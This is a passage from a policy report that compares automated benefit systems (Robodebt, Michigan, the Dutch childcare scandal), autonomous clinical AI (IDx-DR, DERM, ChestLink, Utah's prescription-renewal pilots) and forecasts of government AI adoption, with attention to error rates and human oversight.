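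Claimants sued in 2015. The settlement covers fraud findings that the system made up to 31 August of that year (State of Michigan, *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April*, 2023). A court did not give final approval to the $20 million deal until January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

About 3,000 people shared the settlement and were to get back more than the state had wrongly taken from them, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency's errors had affected about 40,000 people, but not all of them had lost money, and Michigan Public (2022) reports that the settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date. The replacement computer system cost $78 million,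 far more than the settlement.

### Dutch officials and a risk score

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a different kind of failure, because officials handled the cases. From 2013, the tax administration used a statistical model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect.

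One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality has no bearing on whether a family paid its childcare bill, but it could make an official more likely to examine the family's claim.

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the official checking a high-scoring application did not know why it had scored highly. The check therefore could not correct the score. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score might have discounted it, but one who saw only that the file was "high risk" had a reason to look harder for faults. The problem went beyond automation bias, because even a sceptical official had no explanation to evaluate.

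Once officials found a fault, the repayment rule caused most of the harm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and prove it. Suppose a family received €10,000 in benefit over a year and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove payments of only €900. The tax administration often treated the whole €10,000 as wrongly paid. If it had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing payment, the family would have had to repay €1,000. The rule could ruin a family financially even when an official read every document correctly and applied the rule as the agency understood it.

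Some of the victims were not selected by the model. When investigators suspected fraud at a childminding agency, they sometimes stopped the benefits of every parent who used it before establishing whether a particular parent had done anything wrong. These group decisions were mostly made by officials. Replacing the model with random selection would have made the checks less discriminatory, but it would not have protected those parents or made the repayment rule less harsh.

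Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict rule for years, until October 2019. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax administration wrote that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

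### Who could have stopped them

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Statistical model, with officials deciding |
| Sound data | No, yearly income for a fortnightly test | No, mismatches used as proof of fraud | No, nationality used as a sign of risk |
| Legal authority | No | Not for penalties without a hearing | Not for using nationality; courts upheld the strict repayments until 2019 |
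| Notice and reasons | Letters went astray and did not explain the debt | Many people learned too late | Neither parents nor officials knew the reasons for a score |
| Working appeal | For individuals, but the method continued | Often too late to prevent collection | Not against the strict rule until 2019 |
| Early warning inside government | Late 2014, before launch | Unclear; claimants sued in 2015 | March 2017 at the latest |
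| End of the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 for the strict rule |

Every one of these governments had people with the power to stop the system, and the Australian department did pause Robodebt in 2017. But its leaders had promised savings. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme, and managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. Giving an official the power to stop a system is therefore not enough if using it would count as missing a target.

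Michigan's system ended soonest, after less than two years. Robodebt ran for more than four, and the Dutch tax administration was still applying the strict repayment rule six years after it began using the risk model. Michigan's system still produced tens of thousands of false accusations in that time, so these durations are not a fair ranking of the safeguards. An agency that expects courts to catch its mistakes has to consider how many decisions its software will make before a case reaches them. At 20,000 letters a week, Robodebt could contact about a million people in a year.

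### A smaller Australian case from 2025

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported another failure of fixed-rule automation in August 2025. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government had unlawfully cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers for not meeting requirements such as looking for work. A change in the law had let officials decide whether to cancel a payment, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without anyone considering the person's circumstances.

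In this case the software became unlawful because the process was not updated when the law changed. Testing it thoroughly before the change would not have revealed the problem. Germany's ban on fully automating decisions that involve discretion is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone reviews existing software whenever parliament adds discretion to a rule. The responsible department identified the problem itself and paused the cancellations in July 2024, before the Ombudsman investigated, but the cancellations had already gone on for more than two years.

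### Officials make mass errors without machines

Supporters of automation can fairly point out that human administration has also produced scandals. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion. Some of the errors dated from 1985. Caseworkers had to apply complicated rules largely by hand, with outdated computer systems, and they repeatedly overlooked increases owed to widows, married women and people over 80.

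Fixed-rule software might have prevented many of the pension errors, because it would have checked every pensioner's age. The pension case also shows that scattered human mistakes can go unnoticed for longer than a software fault. Refusing to automate after Robodebt would not by itself protect claimants from widespread errors.

Michigan's unemployment agency overpaid claims by an estimated $3.9 billion during the pandemic, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021). Its leaders had outlined the tradeoff between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments in a presentation to the governor's office. Software processed the claims, but people decided how much risk to accept. People had also set the agency's earlier, stricter policy of treating an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

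This defence is weaker for Robodebt. The averaging method was wrong whether a person or a computer applied it, and a 2015 version of the scheme used staff instead of the online system. However, the older reviews that Robodebt replaced were slower but much safer, because officers generally sought better evidence before raising a debt. Automation made it easy to skip that step for hundreds of thousands of people.

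### What case reports can and cannot show

An inquiry can compel witnesses, read internal emails and reconstruct a decision step by step. A benchmark could have shown that averaging produced wrong debts, but it could not have shown that officials had received legal advice and left it out of a Cabinet proposal. Inquiry records are the best evidence of how institutions respond when someone tells them that a system is failing.

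These inquiries can't be used to work out how often automated systems fail. Journalists, courts and parliaments investigate systems because something went badly wrong, so a collection of inquiries covers almost nothing but failures. Three disasters could come from four automated systems or four thousand. Sweden's 121 million automatic decisions in a single year received far less attention because most were uneventful.

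The same selection makes it hard to tell which missing condition causes a disaster. All three failed systems gave people poor notice of decisions or poor reasons for them, but many systems that never caused a scandal may do the same. Sweden's parental benefit had no permanent random checks in 2020 and still avoided anything like Robodebt, perhaps because its software could only approve claims. To measure how much a safeguard matters, researchers would need to compare failed systems with similar ones that did not fail, including some that lacked the same safeguard.

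Case reports also over-represent harm that people notice. Someone who receives a demand for A$2,741 is more likely to go to a lawyer or a journalist than someone who is slightly underpaid, as happened in Sweden. In all three main cases, the state was taking money back or penalising people, so they provide little evidence of how often automated approvals fail. A reader who relied on them could wrongly conclude that only refusals and debts need checking.

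Hindsight also distorts the record. Once a scheme has failed, the memo that warned against it is easy to find and looks decisive. But departments receive legal warnings about projects that later turn out well, and royal commissions don't investigate those. A single warning in an agency's files is therefore weak evidence that its system will fail. This doesn't excuse the people who ran Robodebt, who had repeated warnings and tribunal decisions as well as the original advice.

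Even a court's account of what went wrong can change when more documents appear. In 2021 the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred the explanation of a massive blunder. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. In June 2026 another judge approved up to A$548.5 million more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), and found the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing by officials especially strong from 2017 onwards. Anyone relying on the 2021 judgment alone would have focused on incompetence and missed the concealment.

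## Health services where AI acts without a clinician

Health has the most explicit tests of readiness. A company that wants software to act without a clinician usually has to show a regulator beforehand how often the software is wrong, whereas Australia's government launched Robodebt without properly evaluating its own trials. Regulators also approve one defined task at a time, so permission to look for diabetic eye disease does not extend to glaucoma, even if the same photograph shows both. A biopsy or a specialist's examination can often show whether the software was right. Utah's recent pilots depart from this pattern.

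### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye before the patient notices anything wrong. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first software to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

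Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues ran the trial behind that decision, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the rest. Expert readers at a separate centre judged the same patients from more detailed images than the software had. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them, or about 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, or about 90%.

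The software therefore missed 25 patients, about one in eight. This is less alarming than it would be in a test for a fast-growing cancer, because this disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another test a year later. Many people with diabetes also skip the specialist's examination. In a later randomised trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, every young patient offered the AI test on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist.

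Doctors were slow to adopt the technology. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for it in a large set of US insurance records running to mid-2023, five years after the FDA's decision.

### Skin cancer in England

Family doctors in England urgently refer patients with suspicious moles to hospital, and most of these patients do not have cancer. DERM, an AI system made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses a magnified photograph of the mole and can discharge the patient if it classes the mole as harmless. At first, hospitals had a dermatologist check the cases that DERM would have discharged, but some later dropped that check.

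In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the English health service, conditionally recommended DERM. Hospitals may use it for three years if they collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin, few of whom were included in the earlier studies. The evidence review for NICE found that DERM detected about 96% of cancers and correctly cleared about 65% of harmless lesions. At those rates, around half of patients could avoid seeing a dermatologist, but DERM would miss a small number of cancers.

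### How a limit on missed cancers sets the discharge rate

Software that checks patients for skin cancer gives each one a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score below which it may discharge a patient without a clinician's review. A lower cut-off misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people to a dermatologist.

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 referrals, and 600 of these patients have cancer. The first row below uses roughly the accuracy reported in the NICE review. The accuracy figures in the other rows are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

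| Cancers detected | Harmless cases cleared | Cancers missed | Patients discharged | Missed cancers among those discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 65% | 24 | 6,134 (61%) | 1 in 256 |
| 98% | 50% | 12 | 4,712 (47%) | 1 in 393 |
| 99% | 35% | 6 | 3,296 (33%) | 1 in 549 |
| 99.5% | 20% | 3 | 1,883 (19%) | 1 in 628 |

If the health service accepts at most one missed cancer in every 500 discharges, the software may discharge only a third of patients, although 94% of all patients are healthy. Each further step requires more appointments for each extra cancer found. Moving from the first row to the third finds 18 more cancers and requires 2,838 more appointments, or about 158 per extra cancer. Moving from the third row to the fourth requires 471 per extra cancer.

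The choice of statistic can hide this trade-off. In the first row, 99.6% of the discharged patients are free of cancer, but a hospital that discharged everybody without looking would score 94% on the same measure. The share of cancers detected is more informative but harder to establish. To show that the software misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the hospital would need it to detect about 300 cancers in a row, which would take about 5,000 referrals.

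The right limit also depends on what dermatologists miss and on the type of cancer. A missed melanoma can kill, but the most common skin cancer rarely spreads, so a single limit would be too lax for melanoma or too strict for the other.

### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident they are normal. It leaves the rest to radiologists.

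Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the software on 1,529 past X-rays from Danish hospitals. It would have correctly reported 120 as normal. That is 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of the total, because most patients at these hospitals had something wrong. It would have wrongly reported 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more, although radiologists may leave out findings that don't matter for treatment.

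In a second study, Plesner and colleagues set another company's software to three levels of caution and ran it on 1,961 X-rays, of which 730 were unremarkable.

| Abnormal X-rays detected | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 9% |
| 99% | 344 | 18% |
| 98% | 385 | 20% |

Raising the accepted miss rate from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubled the work the software could take over, but raising it further to 2% added little. A hospital would probably choose 0.1% or 1%.

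The researchers also set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did. At that setting, 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. An agency that compared only the number of mistakes would have rated the software and the radiologists as equal. Both studies used old images, so no patient's treatment depended on the results. A clinic with healthier patients could expect the software to clear a larger share of X-rays.

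### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription is more like benefits work than reading an X-ray is, because the decision depends on records and a person's answers to questions. Doctronic, a US company, has built an AI agent that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. State and federal laws reserve this job for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

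The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service opened in January 2026. A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
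2. The software reads the photograph and compares it with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

Rosa Hale's council had nothing like the second step. If Doctronic's software misreads a dose, the dose should not match the pharmacy record, and the case then goes to a doctor. Cases also go to a doctor when they fall outside the guidelines, are too complex or suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system.

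The original list of 192 drugs includes vitamins, painkillers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

The drug list is riskier than it first appears. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) defends the list partly on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the memorandum also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for two blood thinners, an anti-clotting drug and a diuretic on the list, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

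### When doctors stop checking

The agreement sets three stages of review. In the first, which is the only one with a human in the loop, doctors review every decision for 250 patients before the prescription renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal has reached the pharmacy. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for such a long list of drugs. Spread evenly, 250 patients would be 1.3 per drug, and all 1,250 would be between six and seven. Even if 250 cases had no serious errors, that would only rule out an overall serious error rate above about 1.2%, and it would show very little about any single drug.

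Published accounts of the stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 checks, a much stronger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than reviewing every case.

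Utah has since approved similar stages for other companies. Under rules from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that its system would write first prescriptions for acne after scanning the patient's face, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

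| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two doctors each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Continuing review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus all escalations and side effects |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

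Legion and Nolla must reach a stated figure, but Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure without setting a required result. The state therefore has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, when the company is already pressing to move to the next stage. Nolla also needs the state's written approval for each new stage. Its condition of no serious adverse events is weaker than it sounds, because the first stage covers only 100 patients.

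*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, by August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the state has also asked its medical licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### Doctronic's early results

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

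At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second doctor would agree with the first on 22 of those. Without prior review, all 65 would go straight to a pharmacy, though they would not necessarily harm anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, states that the disagreements reported by then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

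The 97% figure overstates the system's performance because only the cases in which the first doctor disagreed with it got a second opinion. Second doctors would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctor approved. Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that Legion has to reach, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

When the system declined on clinical grounds to renew a prescription, doctors considered it too cautious in 31% of cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients it turns away unnecessarily, but results from the cautious version would not show how safe the new version was.

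Doctronic's own doctors supplied these results from a small sample. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah also reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This comparison is useful because no system could match every doctor if doctors differ among themselves. But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, a reviewer might, like the AI, approve a blood thinner without knowing about the fall.

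The eye-disease trial avoided this problem by giving the expert readers their own, better images. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But that study covered diagnosing and treating new complaints, not deciding whether a long-standing prescription was still suitable.

Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the results so far come from supervised operation. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

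### Who is liable

The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring the service, and requires it to cover any claims against the two state offices that signed the agreement. Harmed patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals.

But Doctronic told patients in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot. A patient who had read the original terms might reasonably have concluded that suing was pointless, so a regulator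 needs to check what a company tells its users as well as what it has agreed with the state.

### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without that judgement can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

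The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the pilot at that stage, but it did not settle whether the later stages would be safe. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

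Officials made a better argument in their May memorandum, which compares the AI with how people already get prescriptions renewed. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's permission. The memorandum also concedes the comparison's main weakness: pharmacists talk to patients face to face and emergency doctors can examine them, while a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness.

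The office therefore considered requiring access to full medical records. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and many of them might lose the service. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask for the records or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines both. This keeps the service open to people without a regular provider, who may need it most, although the AI also has the least information about them.

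Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*). They are right to compare the service with existing care, but the number overstates what faster renewals could achieve. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, puts the share due to difficulty getting a prescription at about 30%, and that includes people who cannot afford the drug. State officials wrote in their status report that they did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

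The hardest objection to answer is from the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors. It wrote that a system's agreement with doctors does not by itself establish safety, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or treats some groups worse. It opposes autonomous renewals until such evidence exists. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable and calls the pilot "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards. Both could be right, since a cautious pilot can still produce too little evidence.

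### What benefits and licensing offices could copy

The clinical cases use much the same method. A developer picks a narrow task and compares the software with clinicians or an expert standard. Where review continues after launch, doctors check every case at first and then gradually fewer, and somebody monitors the service afterwards. Utah differed by collecting most of its evidence on renewals after patients had started using the service.

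An agency could most easily copy the use of a narrow task. "Deciding housing benefit" is too broad, but "reading the amount and frequency of a private pension from a letter" has a right answer. Hale's council could set an acceptable error rate, then test its software on old letters against amounts the pension providers have confirmed.

Staged review might work better for benefits than for prescriptions, because a council that pays monthly could have officials review every new award between the software's decision and the first payment. The council should not be the only judge of when to move to the next stage, because it gains from the savings. In Nolla's case, the state of Utah makes that decision, but few benefits agencies have an equivalent outside body.

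The comparison with an expert standard is the hardest part to copy. An agency can later check a claimant's income against pay records, but no later evidence will settle whether a hardship was exceptional or whether an official should have believed a claimant's account. For those decisions, the agency could ask several experienced officials to judge the same cases separately, without seeing the software's answer. Their shared answer is a usable standard if they agree 95% of the time, but if they agree only 70% of the time, a high score for the software would mostly show that it had learned one office's habits.

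An agency's licensing decisions can also hide evidence of its mistakes. A crash may reveal that a driving permit was wrongly granted, but an applicant who was wrongly refused cannot show that they would have driven safely. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Patients discharged by software do not usually have a biopsy, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient comes back. The eye-disease trial dealt with this by having experts assess every patient, including those the software cleared. A licensing office could similarly gather new evidence on a random sample of both refusals and approvals.

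Doctronic's patients choose the service and can ask for a doctor at any time, so people who distrust it can stay away. Consent means less for a housing-benefit claimant, who has only one council to apply to. Results from volunteers may therefore look better than results from everyone who needs the service, and an agency would have to include people who struggle with online forms in its tests from the start.

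## Forecasts of readiness compared with what governments have done

In Utah's pilots, doctors can stop checking renewals in advance only after they have reviewed a set number of cases. Forecasts and government targets for AI usually set a date instead, and often leave unclear what has to happen by then. Two British forecasts are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### Two British forecasts about jobs

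In October 2016 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that up to 861,000 public-sector jobs in the UK, or 16% of the total, "could be automated by 2030". It estimated in *Automation set to transform public services* (2016) that this could save up to £17 billion in wages. Deloitte sells advice to public bodies, so it stood to gain if they acted on the forecast.

In February 2017, the think tank Reform published *Work in progress*, in which Hitchcock, Laycock and Sundorph (2017) estimated that technology could replace 248,860 administrative jobs. More than half of these were in central government, where Reform expected the change to take 10 to 15 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. Reform is a charity and had less to gain than Deloitte. But the two had published a joint report the year before, and both forecasts drew on research from Oxford University, so they aren't independent.

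Reform's total is the sum of four estimates.

| Staff | Number | Basis of the estimate | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government administrators | 137,460 | 96% probability | 131,962 |
| NHS administrators outside primary care | 112,726 | 81% probability | 91,308 |
| Receptionists in general practice | – | One provider's staffing ratio | 24,000 |
| Police administrators | 1,640 | 97% probability | 1,590 |

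The probabilities come from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated how likely it was that computers could do each of about 700 occupations. Hitchcock and colleagues multiplied the number of staff by the probability to estimate job losses (137,460 × 0.96 = 131,962). But a 96% chance that software can do a job does not mean an employer will remove 96% of the people who do it. The receptionist figure is based on the assumption that every practice could match one pioneering provider.

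Nothing on this scale has happened so far. The UK's public sector employed about 5.3 million people in mid-2016 and 6.21 million in June 2026, according to ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). The two figures are not exactly comparable, because some large organisations have moved between the public and private sectors. The Civil Service had 558,000 staff in March 2026, or 524,000 full-time equivalents. Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* reports that both were the highest since 2005.

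The total workforce can grow even when a lot of work is automated, so the number of clerical staff is a better test of automation. The share of civil servants in the most junior grades fell from 37.9% in 2016 to 24.5% in 2026, according to *Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026). The Institute for Government's *Civil service grades* counts 118,625 people in those grades in 2025, 47% fewer than in 2010. The institute sees clear evidence of automation in the tax and benefits departments, but it considers grade inflation the main cause of the decline. Departments promote people early or advertise jobs at higher grades because pay has not kept up with prices.

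If Reform's forecast had already come true, only about 5,500 of the 137,460 central government administrators would be left. The institute's figure of 118,625 may not cover the same staff, but different definitions could hardly explain such a large gap. The forecast still has up to six years to run, and the decline could speed up because AI models are now far more capable than those available in 2017.

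Neither forecast can strictly be proved wrong, because both said only what "could" happen. Deloitte also made projections that are easier to check, including a fall in the number of local government administrators from 87,000 in 2015 to 4,000 by 2030.

According to Reform's web summary of *Work in progress*, existing technology, including websites and chatbots, could automate the jobs. If that was true in 2017, something other than the technology has held departments back since, and better models won't necessarily remove the obstacle. But the tax authority had shown that large cuts were possible by reducing its workforce from 96,000 to 60,000 in the decade to 2015, partly by moving services online.

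*Thousands of jobs to go as govt overhauls public service* (Taylor, 2026) reports that New Zealand's government wants 55,000 public servants by mid-2029, down from more than 65,000 in 2023. Ministers plan to use AI but also to merge agencies, so they could reach this target without letting software decide any cases. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of how much AI operates without supervision.

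### Gartner's forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Gartner sells research and advice to both buyers and suppliers of technology. Gartner (2024) expected fear of public failure and a lack of trust to slow governments' use of generative AI with citizens. In June, Gartner (2025) was sceptical about agent projects in general, not specifically those in government. That September, Gartner (2025) expected agents to spread quickly through public services. Gartner (2026) then made two forecasts about automated decisions.

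| Published | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Less than 25% of government organisations will have citizen-facing services that use generative AI | 2027 |
| June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | End of 2027 |
| September 2025 | 60% of government agencies will use agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens, up from less than 10% in 2025 | 2029 |
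| March 2026 | "At least 80% of governments will deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making" | 2028 |
| March 2026 | 70% of agencies will require explainable AI and a human in the loop "for all automated decisions that impact citizen service delivery" | 2029 |

The two forecasts from March 2026 can both come true, even though a decision that needs human approval is not fully automated. This is partly because one forecast counts governments and the other counts agencies. For example, among ten governments with 20 agencies each, the 80% forecast is correct if eight governments each have one agency that uses an agent for routine decisions, which is only 8 of the 200 agencies. If 140 agencies require a human in the loop, the 70% forecast is correct too.

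Gartner also uses "human in the loop" more loosely than this report does, to mean that people keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases. Suppose a licensing office receives 10,000 renewals a month, and its AI agent grants 9,000 and passes 1,000 to officials. The office might satisfy Gartner's description, and it would help to fulfil both forecasts. But the 9,000 renewals would be unsupervised decisions, because nobody would have looked at them before they took effect.

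Under the stricter meaning, an official would have to approve all 10,000. The agent could still gather the documents and propose each result, and Gartner might well count that as automating routine decisions. Both forecasts could therefore be right whether agents decide most routine cases or none.

The cancellation forecast is also consistent with the others, since a government that starts ten agent projects and cancels four still has six. Cancellation isn't always a failure, because an agency that tests an agent and finds too many errors should stop. Gartner attributed the expected cancellations to rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, and one of its analysts described most projects in 2025 as early experiments.

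Gartner's March 2026 release does not explain how Gartner arrived at the 80% figure. It cites a survey of 138 people in government organisations, but the results it gives are about obstacles and motives. For example, 41% named disconnected strategies as a key challenge and 31% named legacy systems. Neither result shows how many governments intend to let agents make decisions. The release also recommends "decision intelligence", an approach to designing and auditing decisions, and directs Gartner's clients to further reading on it.

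The forecast for 60% of agencies is the most demanding of the five because each agency would have to automate more than half of its transactions with citizens, not just use an agent somewhere. The share of agencies doing so would have to grow at least sixfold in four years. However, simple enquiries, such as questions about opening hours, might count as transactions.

### The United Arab Emirates' two-year target

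The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the boldest of these government targets. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the federal government would move half of its work to agentic AI within two years. The government has a reputational interest in the programme, which officials present as a way to strengthen the country's global leadership.

The wording of the UAE's goal has varied. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) quotes it as transforming "50 per cent of its sectors, services and processes". *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) describes it as converting half of operations, services and tasks. According to the Arabic newspaper report *عمر العلماء* (خليل, 2026), AI minister Omar Al Olama spoke in October of agents delivering 50% of federal services within the next two years, which would put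 the deadline at October 2028.

These versions could give very different results depending on whether they count services or transactions. In the Alan Turing Institute's count of British services, vehicle-tax checks made up most of the transactions. A government with a similar pattern could pass 50% of transactions by converting one service. It could also convert half of its services with little effect on most people.

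It is also unclear how much of the work an agent must do. A visa service might count as transformed if an agent just answers applicants' questions or prepares files for officers, or it might count only if the agent issues visas. Some of the work may not involve the public. The August workshop that ANI describes was about strategy, policy, forecasting and government performance. An agent that drafts a ministry's yearly plan could count towards the target without deciding anyone's case.

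By late November 2026, almost a third of the way through the two years, the programme had the following in place:

- a strategy for agentic AI, approved by the cabinet
- FedAI, a shared platform meant to give government bodies access to AI models and let them share tools
- a first group of 17 national and international technology partners
- a plan to train 80,000 federal employees

Gokulan's report gives no count of services already converted. Mira, an AI assistant for government services, is due in March 2027. A training plan and a list of suppliers are not evidence that any service is ready, although preparation has to come first and a shared platform could let many agencies move quickly once it works.

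Under the strategy, the government also wants to cut the time its operations take by at least 50% and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%. The second target is hard to interpret. A service that is already right 95% of the time cannot become 90% more accurate, but it could make 90% fewer errors, which would reduce its error rate from 5% to 0.5%. To show that, the government would have to measure the error rate before deploying the agents.

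Officials say people will stay in charge. The guiding principle at the August workshop was "human leads, AI enables". Al Olama described a "control tower" for the whole federal government, which logs what agents do and how they reach decisions so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This goes further than the one-off project approvals German officials described.

None of this requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. A control tower provides human-on-the-loop oversight or later review, depending on how quickly staff can step in. If agents handled a million cases a month and staff read 1% of the logs, staff would review 10,000 cases and rely on other AI systems to check the rest. Those systems might share the agents' blind spots, as models from different companies did in Google's test of simple questions.

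The deadline also creates a risk that ministries in the UAE will deploy agents despite poor results, because delaying one may mean missing a national target. Utah, by contrast, can delay the next stage of a pilot if the results are poor. Robodebt's managers faced similar pressure to the UAE's ministries because they had promised savings. The UAE could reduce this risk by letting ministries count a well-tested decision not to automate as progress. The 50% figure isn't based on tests of the services. It is close to the share of functions that the World Economic Forum's experts rated as medium or high, but those ratings assumed supervised agents.

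### Britain's trial of agents for citizens

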